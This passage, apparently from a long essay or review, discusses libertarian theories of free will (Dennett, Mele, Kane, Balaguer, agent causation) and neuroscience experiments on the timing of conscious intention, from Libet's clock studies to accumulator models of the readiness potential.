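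The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a reply along these lines, which rejects the second step. Bob's reasons for cheating made it more likely that he would cheat, and they caused his decision without determining it. If he had tossed the coin, his wish to do the right thing would have explained that decision. Either decision would therefore have an explanation. It is less clear whether the reply explains why Bob cheated rather than tossing the coin, because he would have been just as tempted to cheat if he had tossed it.

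### Chance before the weighing

In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), Daniel Dennett designed a model for libertarians, though he is not one himself. He imagines a woman named Jones who has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and at Swarthmore. She thinks about the salaries, the students, the teaching load and a few other things, and picks Swarthmore. After phoning to accept, she thinks of something else and realises that she would have chosen Chicago if she had thought of it in time.

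Jones starts with her settled beliefs and preferences. Which considerations occur to her during the week is partly undetermined. She discards the irrelevant ones, weighs the rest, and reaches a decision that those considerations explain. Someone who knew what had occurred to her could predict her choice, but nobody could have predicted it at the start of the week.

Much of this can happen unconsciously. Dennett allows that people may reject some considerations "consciously or unconsciously". He thinks Jones is the author of her decision because she selects intelligently from the considerations that occur to her, as someone does when inventing a proof. She also decides when to stop thinking, knowing that she may have missed something.

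He puts the chance at this stage because he thinks it would be useless or harmful anywhere else. It could settle which of several hundred identical cans of soup a shopper picks, but libertarians want more freedom than that. If it came after the weighing, it could only overrule the conclusion the person had just reached.

Mele proposed a modest version of this idea in 1995. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it lets chance affect only those beliefs whose coming to mind the person would not control even if determinism were true. She therefore loses little or no control compared with a person in a determined world. Her judgement about what is best can determine her decision, and her decision can determine her action. She also gains what Mele calls ultimate control, which requires that nothing wholly outside her was ever enough to cause the decision.

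Two-stage models answer the luck objection by placing the chance event before the decision. Shortly before noon, Bob might or might not remember how ashamed he felt the last time he cheated. If he remembers, that memory leads him to toss the coin, so a difference in Bob before noon explains the difference in what he decides.

But whether Bob remembers is still a matter of luck. Libertarians usually argue that if a person has no say in whether something happens, and no say in what follows from it, then the result is not up to him. They use this principle against compatibilists, but it seems to apply equally to Bob if a stray memory determines his choice.

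Dennett doubted that his model needed real chance. Computers generate "random" numbers by a fully determined procedure, and thoughts that came to Jones in a determined but patternless way would work just as well as thoughts that came by chance. The model gives a good reason to think that a decision can be free even when the unconscious processing behind it involves chance, though it does little to show that free decisions require chance.

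### Kane's competing efforts

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, places the undetermined event in the choice itself, but only in some choices. People usually act from a character they already have, and Kane thinks they can do so freely even when that character determines what they do, provided they are partly responsible for having it. That responsibility would require an endless series of earlier actions unless some of those actions were undetermined. Kane calls the undetermined ones self-forming actions.

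Kane's usual example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and get help for moral reasons, but she also wants to go on because of her ambition. Kane proposes that she tries to make both choices at once. Each effort runs in its own network of neurons, and each network creates noise that interferes with the other. The conflict may also make her brain so sensitive that undetermined events in single neurons affect the result. It is therefore undetermined which effort will succeed, but either way she makes a choice she was trying to make, for reasons she endorses in making it.

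Kane answers the luck objection by treating chance as an obstacle to what the agent is trying to do. An assassin aims at a prime minister, and undetermined events in his nervous system may make his arm waver. If he hits his target, he is as guilty as a steadier assassin would be, even though he had only a 50% chance of success. But he has just one aim, so a miss would be mere chance. The businesswoman has two aims, and when one of her efforts fails, it is because the other has succeeded. Kane agrees that the undetermined noise in her brain reduces her control over each effort, but it also means that she could have done otherwise willingly and for a reason.

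Critics find the double effort the hardest part of the theory to accept. *Kane is Not Able* endorses two objections from Leigh Vicens, who argues that it is irrational to try to make two choices that exclude each other, and that it is hard to make sense of trying to form a particular intention, as opposed to trying to make up one's mind. Kane points out that brains carry out many tasks in parallel, which makes it believable that a brain could pursue both choices, but not that a reasonable person would.

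We blame the assassin because he freely tried to kill someone, so comparing the businesswoman to him helps only if her efforts are free too. Kane traces the freedom of her efforts partly to her earlier self-forming actions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't explain what makes the efforts behind her first self-forming actions free.

Mele argues that Kane cannot avoid the problem of luck by supposing that one of Bob's efforts wins shortly before he chooses, because settling the matter 200 milliseconds before noon only moves the luck back by 200 milliseconds.

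Mele thinks libertarians should prefer what he calls his daring view, which keeps the chance at the moment of decision but drops the double effort. He does not hold it himself, because he is undecided about whether free will is compatible with determinism. On the daring view, Bob's past choices affect how likely he is to cheat, and he can be responsible for those odds. These choices start in childhood, for example when a small boy resists snatching his sister's toy. Mele finds it implausible that the boy deserves no credit at all just because he might have snatched it. The boy only has to deserve a little credit, so the luck objection is less threatening here, and his responsibility can grow as he gets older. A critic can reply that many small pieces of luck do not add up to deserving credit or blame.

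### Lemos's defence of Kane

Harris thinks randomness does not help the case for free will. He asks how having a second cup of coffee would be an exercise of his will if a random release of neurotransmitters had led him to do it. He says a person whose thoughts and actions all began this way would be "blown about by an internal wind".

Lemos (2017), in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*, replies that libertarians need not hold that every free action is undetermined. When he sees a woman drop her purse and hands it back without thinking, his character probably determines what he does. He still acts freely if earlier self-forming actions helped to make him that kind of person. Even a self-forming action is not due to chance alone, because the person's own effort causes the choice. This answers the internal wind objection, but Harris could still ask what the businesswoman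 did to make one effort succeed over the other, since she was making both.

In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett raises two objections to Kane. In one, he imagines that the neurons supplying a woman's indeterminism die, and that doctors replace them with a radio link to decaying radium in a laboratory. If chance in her neurons could help make her free, then chance transmitted by radio should too, which Dennett expects people to find hard to accept. Lemos accepts it, provided that the device responds to her competing efforts as the neurons did. On Lemos's view, something outside the woman's skull can therefore play a part in her own choice.

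The other objection concerns 100 murderers. Sixty have brain disorders or had upbringings bad enough to excuse them, ten are borderline, and thirty are healthy and had normal upbringings. On Kane's theory, even the thirty are responsible only if some of their past choices were undetermined, and nobody can find out whether any were.

Lemos concedes this but answers that compatibilists can pick out the guilty only if compatibilism is true, and he uses a case from Bruce Waller to argue that it is not. Ann and Barbara each have to choose between a weekend at the beach and keeping a promise to help a friend move. Barbara thinks for longer, remembers some relevant facts and keeps her promise, while Ann stops thinking too soon and goes to the beach. Lemos argues that it is unfair to blame Ann if causes beyond her control made her stop when she did.

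Adding chance alone would not make it fairer. On a two-stage model, chance could have kept the relevant facts from occurring to Ann, and she would have had no more control over that than over a determined lapse. Lemos therefore needs something like Kane's competing efforts, but he admits there is not enough evidence that anyone's choices work that way. He would still hold the thirty murderers responsible, on moral and practical grounds, because he thinks people's dignity depends on the idea that they can deserve things. That is weak support for a long prison sentence when the sentence is justified by the claim that the prisoner deserves it.

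### Balaguer's torn decisions

Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, also puts the chance at the moment of choice, but without the two efforts. He focuses on torn decisions, in which a person's reasons leave two or more options tied as best and she chooses while still feeling torn. For example, a woman with a tolerable job in a city she loves is offered a post at her dream institution, in a city she hates. After a week of thought she is still undecided, and the deadline has arrived. If all her reasons had favored the new job, she would want them to determine her choice, so Balaguer sees no need for chance there. He also sets aside choices between identical soup cans, because nobody feels torn about those.

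Balaguer's exact condition is that, given the complete state of the universe and the laws of nature, the probabilities of the tied options are roughly equal at the moment of choice, as they seem to her, and that nothing else significantly affects which one she chooses. Only which of the tied options she chooses has to be undetermined. Earlier causes can still determine that she will decide now, that she will take one of these two jobs and that the odds are even, which is partly why Balaguer does not think Libet's results refute him.

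Balaguer's answer to the luck objection depends on what the undetermined event is. He supposes that he will order either chocolate or vanilla ice cream this evening, and that nothing has yet determined which. An undetermined event will then settle which flavor he orders. If decisions are physical events in the brain and his condition holds, that event is his conscious choice, not a random jolt that makes him choose. He concludes that the right kind of indeterminism makes the decision his own, since nothing else settles it.

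This means that chance is not a separate force pushing Bob into his choice. It does not show that he controls the choice, because an event could be random and also feel like choosing. Balaguer argues for control at length in a 2010 book. Another limitation is that Bob's options are not tied if he is convinced that he ought to toss the coin. People who knowingly do wrong, whom we most want to blame, are often in that position.

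Balaguer's condition excludes unconscious influence on the outcome. For example, if Ralph feels completely torn between chocolate pie and apple pie and orders the chocolate, an unconscious state that raised the probability of chocolate to 0.8 would have partly determined his choice. A state that raised it to 1 would have determined the choice completely. Balaguer accepts that unconscious states influence many torn decisions in ways like this, and claims only that they may not influence all of them. He says we currently have no good reason to believe or disbelieve his theory.

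### The person as the cause

Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, and more recently Roderick Chisholm, Richard Taylor and Timothy O'Connor held that a person causes her own free decisions. When water dissolves sugar, most philosophers would say that events involving the water cause the sugar to dissolve. These agent-causal theorists deny that a free decision can be restated in this way. They say that the person's causing it is different from her desires or beliefs causing it, and that nothing determines her to do so.

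On O'Connor's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a person's desires and beliefs give her reasons but do not cause her decision. Which intention she will form is undetermined. Her decision consists in her causing herself to have one of the possible intentions. A desire explains the decision if she already had it, believed that the action would help to satisfy it, and formed the intention in order to satisfy it.

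Critics find it odd that a desire could explain a decision without causing any part of it. When lightning sets fire to dry brush, the dryness helps explain the fire because it makes a causal difference. Randolph Clarke avoids this problem by allowing a person and her reasons to cause her decision together, as long as the reasons do not determine it.

The luck objection applies here too, because Bob could have caused the other decision with exactly the same past. An agent-causal theorist can reply that Bob himself settled which decision he made, so the difference lies in how he used his free will and is not just luck. This is a good reply if causing a decision in this way is a form of control. Some philosophers now argue that things, rather than events, are the causes throughout nature. That makes agent causation less mysterious, but an electron may then also cause events that nothing determined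 it to cause. Bob would have to differ from the electron by acting for a purpose. Derk Pereboom thinks that only agent causation could give people free will, and that the evidence is against it.

### Which processes belong to the chooser

Agent-causal theorists separate a person most sharply from what goes on in her mind. They hold that her desires, conscious or not, are states she has, and that only she can make the decision. An unconscious process might influence her, but if it produced the decision by itself, the decision would not be hers. O'Connor's condition also excludes hidden influences, such as the face that swayed the voter in the polling booth, from the reasons a person acted for.

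Balaguer believes that decisions are brain events, but he also describes unconscious states as external to a person's conscious reasons and thought. That is not quite the same as being external to the person, but he still thinks their influence reduces her authorship of the decision. On his view, if the voter was torn and the face made her more likely to choose the second candidate, her choice was less free. The same would be true if her unadmitted wish for a tough leader swayed her, although on Arpaly and Schroeder's view that wish would make the vote more fully hers.

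Kane counts both of the businesswoman's efforts as part of her. She is "of two minds", but she is one person and identifies with both aims. The efforts may not have to be conscious, since Mele notes that Kane could say people represent them unconsciously. Neil Campbell argues that undetermined actions people seldom notice may meet Kane's conditions for self-forming actions, and he presents this as a problem for the theory. If he is right, people could be shaping their characters without realising it, which is very different from the struggle with temptation that Kane describes.

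Two-stage models leave the most room for unconscious processing, though their defenders need not agree about where the self begins. Laura Ekstrom, who once defended a related theory, held that a person consists of the preferences and beliefs she has formed by reflection, together with her capacity to form them. On that view, a thought that occurs to Jones is only material for her to assess. On Dennett's view, the self is larger and includes the process that produced the thought. Jones can decide freely on either view, because her freedom depends on how she weighs the thought once she has it. The voter's freedom therefore depends on how the face affected her. If it reminded her that she wanted a tough leader, she could weigh that like any other consideration, but if it changed how much weight she gave to everything else, it interfered with the weighing itself.

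## Experiments that time awareness against brain activity

Balaguer's theory requires at least some torn decisions in which nothing unconscious tilts the outcome before the person consciously chooses. Since the early 1980s, experimenters have tried to find out what the brain is doing before that choice. Most have studied small, pointless movements such as flexing a wrist, because it is easy to record exactly when they start.

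In the 1960s, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found that before people move of their own accord, the voltage over the motor areas of the brain slowly becomes more negative for up to a second or more. This change is called the readiness potential. It is too faint to pick out reliably in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment the muscle becomes active and average them.

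### Libet's clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked whether people become aware of wanting to move as early as the readiness potential begins. They tested six students, five of whom gave usable brain recordings. Each student watched a spot of light circle a screen every 2.56 seconds, like a fast second hand on a clock. After at least one full circle, the students flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, the experimenters told them to let the urge appear by itself, without planning when to act.

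A few seconds after each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Researchers call this reported time W. Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active, and Libet and colleagues measured all other times relative to that moment.

The students moved in series of 40, and Libet and colleagues averaged the readiness potential and W over each series. In the most common kind of series, where students said all 40 movements had been spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and the average W was about 200 milliseconds before. The researchers also calculated the gap between the two for each of these series, and it averaged 343 milliseconds. When students recalled planning some of the movements, the readiness potential began about a second before the muscle became active,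 but W was not much earlier than usual.

Results varied widely around these averages. In individual series, the readiness potential began 225 to 1,400 milliseconds before the movement. One student's average W was 54 milliseconds before the movement in one session and 188 in another. In five of the spontaneous series, the readiness potential began an average of only 87 milliseconds before W by one measure of its onset, but 334 by another.

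Averaging also made it impossible to compare brain activity with W for any single movement. A few movements with unusually early brain activity might have made the average start early. Libet and colleagues replied that the averaged readiness potential began before the average W in every series, and that very few individual reports of W were earlier than the averaged onset. This makes it unlikely that a few odd movements produced the result, but it doesn't show that brain activity came before W in every movement.

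Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts a spontaneous movement, or at least starts preparing it, before the person is aware of wanting to move. They also allowed that people might consciously start actions that they have thought about first. Researchers now dispute whether the readiness potential is a sign of either starting a movement or preparing for one.

Libet (1999), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, suggested that the same order of events may hold for all voluntary acts, because W stayed at about 200 milliseconds even when students had planned roughly when to move. But the students did not count that planning when they reported W. Someone who thinks "I'll go in a second or so" and then moves has been conscious of an intention to move for longer than W indicates.

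### Predicting which hand will move

Libet's students always used the right hand, so the readiness potential could not show whether the brain had selected one movement over another. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer (1999) asked eight people to press a key with the left or right index finger, and in some blocks let them choose which. They measured the lateralised readiness potential, which shows how much more active the motor cortex is on the side that controls the moving hand. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) states that this signal began about 800 milliseconds before the movement, while people reported becoming aware about 350 milliseconds before it.

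Haggard and Eimer also compared the trials on which each person reported an early W with those on which they reported a late one. If the readiness potential causes awareness of an intention, it should start earlier when W is earlier. They found no sign of this, but the lateralised signal did start earlier on those trials, so they suggested that the processes behind it might cause the awareness. However, this result depended heavily on two of the eight participants, and a later experiment with a larger group did not reproduce it.

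In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues examined brain activity much further back in time (*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*). They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Twelve people watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with the left or right index finger, then identified the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. In nearly 90% of cases, the letter they chose indicated that they had decided within a second of the button press.

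A computer program learned which patterns of brain activity tended to come before left and right presses, then used them to predict other presses. Its predictions from activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, were better than chance from seven seconds before the decision. Blood oxygen takes a few seconds to respond to brain activity, so Soon and colleagues estimated that the predictive activity came up to ten seconds before the decision. Guggisberg and Mottaz report that these early predictions were 55–60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

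Misreporting the letter could not plausibly account for a gap of seven seconds. Soon and colleagues also doubted that people had consciously chosen a hand early and then waited, because the motor cortex carried no information about the choice until around the time of the press. However, a slight leaning towards one hand could produce 60% accuracy without any early decision. Similarly, a waiter who knows that a customer usually orders the fish can predict the order better than chance before the customer opens the menu.

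Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded 1,019 individual neurons in twelve epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients pressed a button when they felt like it and reported when they had first felt the urge. Of 760 neurons in the medial frontal lobe, the region around the midline at the front of the brain, 55 increased their firing rate and 73 reduced it.

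According to *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016), these changes in brain activity built up over about 1.5 seconds before the reported time of the decision (W). Using recordings from 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, Fried and colleagues could detect a coming decision with over 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before W. When patients chose between two movements, the recordings predicted their choice about 70% of the time, more than a second before W.

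These predictions worked for single movements, so they avoid the problem with Libet's averages. The patients may not be typical, though, since they had severe epilepsy and the electrodes were there to treat it. They also used a clock like Libet's to report when they became aware (W), so any error in W would change the leads of 700 milliseconds and more by the same amount.

The gap also depends on which brain signal researchers measure. Guggisberg and colleagues recorded very fast rhythms in the motor cortex while seven people chose between left and right. The two sides of the brain began to differ 194 milliseconds before the movement, and the average W was 255 milliseconds before it. Awareness came slightly earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. The motor cortex becomes active late in the preparation of a movement, so other areas could have been active earlier,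 as they were in Fried's patients.

### How reliable W is

Libet knew that people make mistakes when they match a feeling to a position on a clock. To measure these errors, he gave the students weak electrical pulses to the hand at unpredictable times and asked when they had felt them. On average they placed the pulse about 50 milliseconds too early, so he sometimes corrected W from 200 to 150 milliseconds. But the average error varied widely between sessions, from 217 milliseconds too early to 157 too late. The students also placed their own movements about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active.

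Experimenters know when a pulse occurred, so they can check the time a person reports for it, but they can't check W, the reported time of becoming aware of an urge, because nobody has an independent record of when that awareness began.

Two later experiments suggest that people partly work out W after they move. Hakwan Lau and colleagues (2007) used a magnetic pulse to stimulate the pre-supplementary motor area, another region involved in preparing movements. As Lavazza describes it, a pulse 200 milliseconds after the movement made people report an earlier W. William Banks and Eve Isham (2009) played a tone between 5 and 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button. The later the tone, the later people said they had intended to press, although they did not notice the delay.

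The pulse and the tone both came after the moment people were trying to report, so neither could have changed when they first became aware of the intention. Banks and Isham's participants seem to have used the tone to judge when they had pressed the button, and then placed their intention shortly before that.

This doesn't overturn Libet's order of events. The tone was never more than 60 milliseconds late, and even a shift in W of that full amount would be small next to a gap of about 350 milliseconds. But these experiments reveal only one source of error, and W may have others that nobody has measured. So it is safer to say that the readiness potential usually starts before people report an intention than to say that the brain decides 350 milliseconds before they do.

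The method also affects the results in other ways. When Soon and colleagues let eight of their participants name any letter, they reported deciding nearly a second before the press on average, much earlier than Libet's 200 milliseconds. *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* reports that the clock's settings can change W. Guggisberg and Mottaz cite several studies in which paying attention to one's decisions made the readiness potential start earlier, so asking for W may change both W and the start of the readiness potential. Libet and colleagues saw no such effect of attention in their own students.

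Damage to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, can also change W. Angela Sirigu and colleagues found that people with this damage could still move when they chose but reported an intention only at about the time they moved. They proposed that this region normally helps the brain predict the coming movement, and that awareness of an intention may depend on that prediction.

Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese combined the results of Libet-style experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis. They found broadly the same order as Libet: brain activity, then the reported intention, then the movement. Only a few studies provided the data needed to compare brain activity with W directly, so the size of that gap is still uncertain. Combining more studies would make the estimate more precise but would not remove an error that all the clock experiments share.

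### Interrupting people before they act

An alternative is to interrupt people and ask whether they intend to do anything. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, tried this with 51 people in two experiments. Participants had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. In some of the pauses between words, a tone sounded and they answered an on-screen question about whether they had been about to type the next word. If they said yes, they had to name the word.

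People were more likely to say yes the closer the tone came to the time when the researchers expected them to start typing. The chance of a yes reached 50% about 1.1 seconds before that time in the first experiment and 1.3 seconds in the second. Both are much earlier than Libet's W. One explanation is that people can notice a weak intention if someone asks about it, but become aware of it unprompted only when it is stronger. Libet's clock method would then have measured only the later stage.

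Huang and colleagues also recorded brain activity in the second experiment. In the last second before the tone, a signal resembling the readiness potential was stronger when people went on to report an intention than when they did not. Because this difference appeared before the question, it is hard to argue that people made up an intention in order to answer it.

The timing is much less certain. The tone stopped people from typing the word, so the researchers had to estimate when they would have begun. When they corrected for possible bias in their method, the estimates moved to about 1.8 or 1.9 seconds. Someone who has just thought of "giraffe" may also say yes because she knows what she will type, even if she has not yet begun preparing to move her fingers. And typing an animal's name serves a purpose, unlike flexing a wrist at random, so comparing these figures with Libet's 550 milliseconds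 cannot show that his students were aware before their readiness potentials began.

Guggisberg and Mottaz had already suggested that awareness of an intention builds up gradually, and that some of the early brain activity may reflect conscious thinking that people don't report because they have not reached a final decision. Huang's results fit this view, but they do not show that anyone in Soon's experiment was conscious of a choice seven seconds ahead.

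### Whether people can still stop

Libet thought his findings left room for free will because people could consciously veto a movement, stopping it while the brain was already preparing it. If W is 150 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active, and the last 50 milliseconds are too late to stop the movement, about 100 milliseconds remain for a veto.

Libet's students sometimes said they had felt an urge to move and suppressed it. But the equipment saved a recording only when the muscle became active, so Libet could not see what their brains had done on those occasions. In another experiment, he asked people to prepare to move at a set time and then stop themselves 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand. A large readiness potential appeared even though they did not move. However, these people knew all along that they were going to stop, so they may never have intended to move.

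Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) made stopping less predictable. People played a game in which they earned points by pressing a button before a stop signal came on. Uithol and Schurger (2016) explain in *Reckoning the Moment of Reckoning in Spontaneous Voluntary Movement* that a computer monitored the readiness potential in real time and gave the stop signal when a movement seemed likely. People could often cancel the movement even after the readiness potential had begun, but only if the signal came about 200 milliseconds or more before they would have started to move.

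The readiness potential therefore does not commit a person to moving. The 200-millisecond limit falls at about the time of Libet's uncorrected W, but it includes the time people in the game needed to see the signal and react to it. Someone who changes her mind without a signal might be able to stop a little later, which would leave some time for a conscious veto. The experiment did not test this possibility, because it only measured how people responded to a signal.

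People can also be wrong about whether they had a chance to stop. Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass asked participants to press a button as fast as possible when a letter appeared. Sometimes a second signal followed, and participants then had to decide whether to press or hold back. Lavazza reports that participants described some presses as decisions when their reaction times showed that they had failed to stop in time. They had apparently mistaken a movement already under way for one they had chosen not to stop.

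Even if people do veto movements, the veto itself may begin unconsciously. Max Velmans suggested that a veto could start unconsciously and still be the person's own free choice. Libet rejected this, comparing such a veto to what people do during an epileptic seizure, for which nobody holds them responsible. The comparison is unconvincing because a student who stops herself from shouting an obscenity at a professor has a reason to stop, while seizure movements do not respond to reasons.

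Libet argued that a conscious veto might not need unconscious preparation. He accepted that unconscious processes could supply the reasons for and against stopping, and that becoming aware of the decision might also take some preparation. But he thought these processes need not settle what the person decides. In 1999 he noted that no experiment counted against this view. Elisa Filevich and colleagues have since found brain activity that precedes decisions to hold back from acting.

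Libet could answer that the activity Filevich found before vetoes influences them without determining them, just as the early patterns in Soon's scans did not reliably predict which button a person would choose. But the same is true of the activity before an urge to move, since people can still cancel the movement. If that activity shows that the urge began unconsciously, the activity Filevich found is a reason to think that vetoes also begin unconsciously.

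## Whether the early brain activity is a decision

If the start of the readiness potential marks the brain's decision to move, that decision comes several hundred milliseconds before people report any intention. But activity can build up before a decision without being part of it. Suppose a shop manager opens a second till whenever eight customers are waiting. If she lines up the ten minutes before each opening and averages the queue lengths, she will see a steady rise. Yet she hadn't decided to open a till when the queue began to grow. At other times the queue reached six and shrank again, but her average leaves those times out because she didn't open a till.

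In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) propose that the readiness potential arises from activity in the motor areas that drifts up and down all the time. On their account, a person moves when this activity happens to reach a threshold.

### The accumulator model

Their participants did Libet's task, but pressed a button instead of flexing a wrist. One equation describes the activity leading up to each press:

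dx = (I − kx) dt + c dW

In each short interval dt, the activity x changes by the amount dx. The units of activity are arbitrary, and time is in seconds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| x | Level of activity | Starts each trial at 0 |
| I | Constant push towards moving, from the demand to press fairly soon | 0.11 |
| k | Leak, the rate at which activity drains away | 0.5 |
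| c | Size of the random fluctuations | 0.1 |
| dW | Random noise, which averages zero | – |
| β | Threshold that triggers the movement | 0.298 |

The noise dW is unrelated to W, the reported time of awareness. The noise is "random" only in the sense that the model does not include its causes, so it could be fully determined.

Without noise, activity would rise until the push and the leak balanced (I = kx), settling at I/k = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. That is below the threshold, so the push alone would never produce a movement. Noise makes activity vary around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1/√1 = 0.1. The threshold is 0.078 above the mean, or 0.78 standard deviations. If crossing the threshold triggered nothing, activity would be above it about a fifth of the time. An ordinary fluctuation is therefore enough to make someone press the button.

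The leak also determines how long fluctuations last. With k at 0.5, activity that is unusually high loses on average about 39% of the excess in one second and 63% in two. This persistence produces the slow ramp:

1. Researchers keep only the stretches of recording that end in a movement, and line them up at that point.
2. In the model, all these stretches end at the threshold, which is higher than the usual level of activity.
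3. Activity changes gradually, so just before the end it was nearly always a little below the threshold.
4. Further back, the stretches have less in common. Activity had been high for a while in some and had only just recovered from a dip in others, so their average is closer to the usual level.
5. The average therefore climbs towards the threshold. Turned upside down, because the readiness potential is a negative voltage, it looks like the curve that Kornhuber and Deecke found.

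A simplified calculation covers all the moments when activity that has settled down stands at 0.298, whether or not it has been there before. On average, the activity was at 0.267 one second earlier, 0.249 two seconds earlier and 0.226 five seconds earlier. The ramp in the full model is steeper, because each trial starts from zero and only the first crossing of 0.298 counts. Two seconds before a press, activity that is about to cross is no different from activity at the same level that is about to fall back.

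Schurger and colleagues chose values for the model's push, leak and threshold to match how long people waited before pressing. With the same values, the model also closely matched the average readiness potential of 14 people until 150 milliseconds before the press.

They then played clicks at random times and asked people to press as fast as possible when they heard one. They predicted that people would respond quickly if their brain activity happened to be near the threshold when the click came. The signal was indeed more negative in the half-second before the click when people responded quickly than when they responded slowly. People could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect, and the researchers also excluded the 4% of trials on which participants said they had been about to move anyway.

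Schurger and colleagues concluded only that the readiness potential could reflect random fluctuations. They add that the same selection affects Fried and colleagues' single-neuron recordings, because each of those also ended in a movement. Distinguishing activity just before a movement from much earlier activity does not show that the patient had already decided to move.

### Similar activity without a movement

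If the early activity is a decision to move, it should be absent when people decide not to move. Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller (2010) asked people to decide, when they heard a tone, whether to tap a key. The activity before the tone was the same whether or not they then tapped the key, so Trevena and Miller argued that Libet had no good reason to treat such activity as the unconscious start of a movement.

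In *Preparing to move and deciding not to move*, Gomes (2010) doubts that the two experiments measured the same thing. Libet's students chose when to move, whereas Trevena and Miller's participants waited for a tone before deciding whether to move. The signal before the tone also barely reached 2 microvolts and grew in a straight line, while Libet's readiness potentials could reach 10 microvolts and rose more abruptly. Gomes thinks the smaller signal reflected people waiting for the tone. He is more interested in a signal after the tone, which is usually linked to preparing a movement but appeared even when people chose not to move. He suggests that they began preparing as soon as they heard the tone and stopped if they decided against moving.

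Other findings suggest that the signal is not specific to deciding on a movement. Guggisberg and Mottaz describe an experiment in which a similar signal began at least 600 milliseconds before a cue told people which button to press. They suspect that much of the readiness potential reflects attention and the expectation of having to act. Lavazza cites work by Alexander and colleagues, who found that the signal was about as large for decisions that involved no movement as for decisions that did. But Guggisberg and Mottaz note that the signal is usually absent before tics and other involuntary movements, so it seems to be connected in some way with voluntary action.

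### Choosing between charities

In most of these experiments, people had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. If fluctuations settle such choices because no reason does, the readiness potential should be weaker when people choose for a reason. Uri Maoz and colleagues tested this in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*.

Eighteen people saw pairs of non-profit organisations they had already rated. In some blocks of trials, they pressed a key to choose which one should receive $1,000. In the others, each organisation received $500 whichever key they pressed. In both kinds of block, people saw the same sort of display, made the same movements and had to respond as soon as they had decided.

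Participants took an average of 2.3 seconds to make deliberate choices and one second to make arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings 91% of the time, while their arbitrary choices matched them 52% of the time, which is close to chance. A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices but not before the deliberate ones. The lateralised signal, which appears later and reflects preparation to move a particular hand, was about the same in both.

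Deliberate decisions took longer, which could have blurred the signal, so Maoz and colleagues compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones. This cut the gap in decision time to about 0.2 seconds, and the readiness potential still differed. The evidence that the signal was completely absent before deliberate choices is weaker. The first statistical analysis was inconclusive, and a second, which measured the signal against a different baseline, gave moderate support for its absence. Five of the 18 people also showed a significant downward slope before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones.

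Maoz and colleagues extended the accumulator model to explain the difference, using two accumulators that race to a threshold, one for each option. For an easy deliberate choice, the push is 0.23 towards the preferred charity and 0.06 towards the other. For an arbitrary choice, the pushes are nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise is almost three times as large. They also suppose that the deliberate race takes place in another part of the brain, called Region X. An electrode over the motor areas would then detect the ramp before an arbitrary choice but miss any build-up in Region X.

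The experiment is therefore good evidence against using the readiness potential as a general sign of unconscious decisions. But it does not show that the deliberate choices were conscious from the start, because people did not report when they became aware of deciding, and activity in Region X could have favored one charity before they knew which one they would choose.

### Evidence that the signal reflects preparation

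Nobody has directly measured the fluctuations that the model relies on. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) shows that a model without fluctuations during the wait can fit the data about as well. In this second model, the starting level and rate of climb vary randomly between trials, but within each trial activity rises in a straight line until it reaches the threshold. The second model also produces realistic waiting times, a readiness potential and faster responses to some clicks.

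On this alternative, what happens at the start of a trial determines when the person will move, several seconds before she reports an intention. But this need not mean that she decided early. The rate at which the brain activity climbs might reflect how impatient she is on that trial, and she can be impatient without having decided when to move.

Bogler and colleagues also think that many accounts of the original model exaggerate the role of noise. They count among these a 2021 review by Schurger and others, *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, which describes spontaneous action as driven by noise when there are no reasons to act. Bogler and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials and added up how much the push and the noise had each contributed when activity reached the threshold. On average, the push had contributed 0.7, before subtracting what leaked away, and the noise about zero. On long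 trials, the noise had mostly held activity down. The push is therefore the main reason someone moves at all, while noise explains why she moves after six seconds rather than nine.

If fluctuations produce the readiness potential, similar ramps should also occur when people do not move. Eoin Travers and colleagues looked for them in 2020. They found stretches of activity that rose over time like the readiness potential but did not match its pattern across the scalp, so they concluded that the resemblance was accidental. Schurger co-wrote this challenge to his own theory, as Discover's *The Ghost of Libet Returns* points out. The search is not decisive, because single recordings are noisy enough to hide real fluctuations. In 2021, Travers and colleagues linked the signal more directly to expecting and planning the movement.

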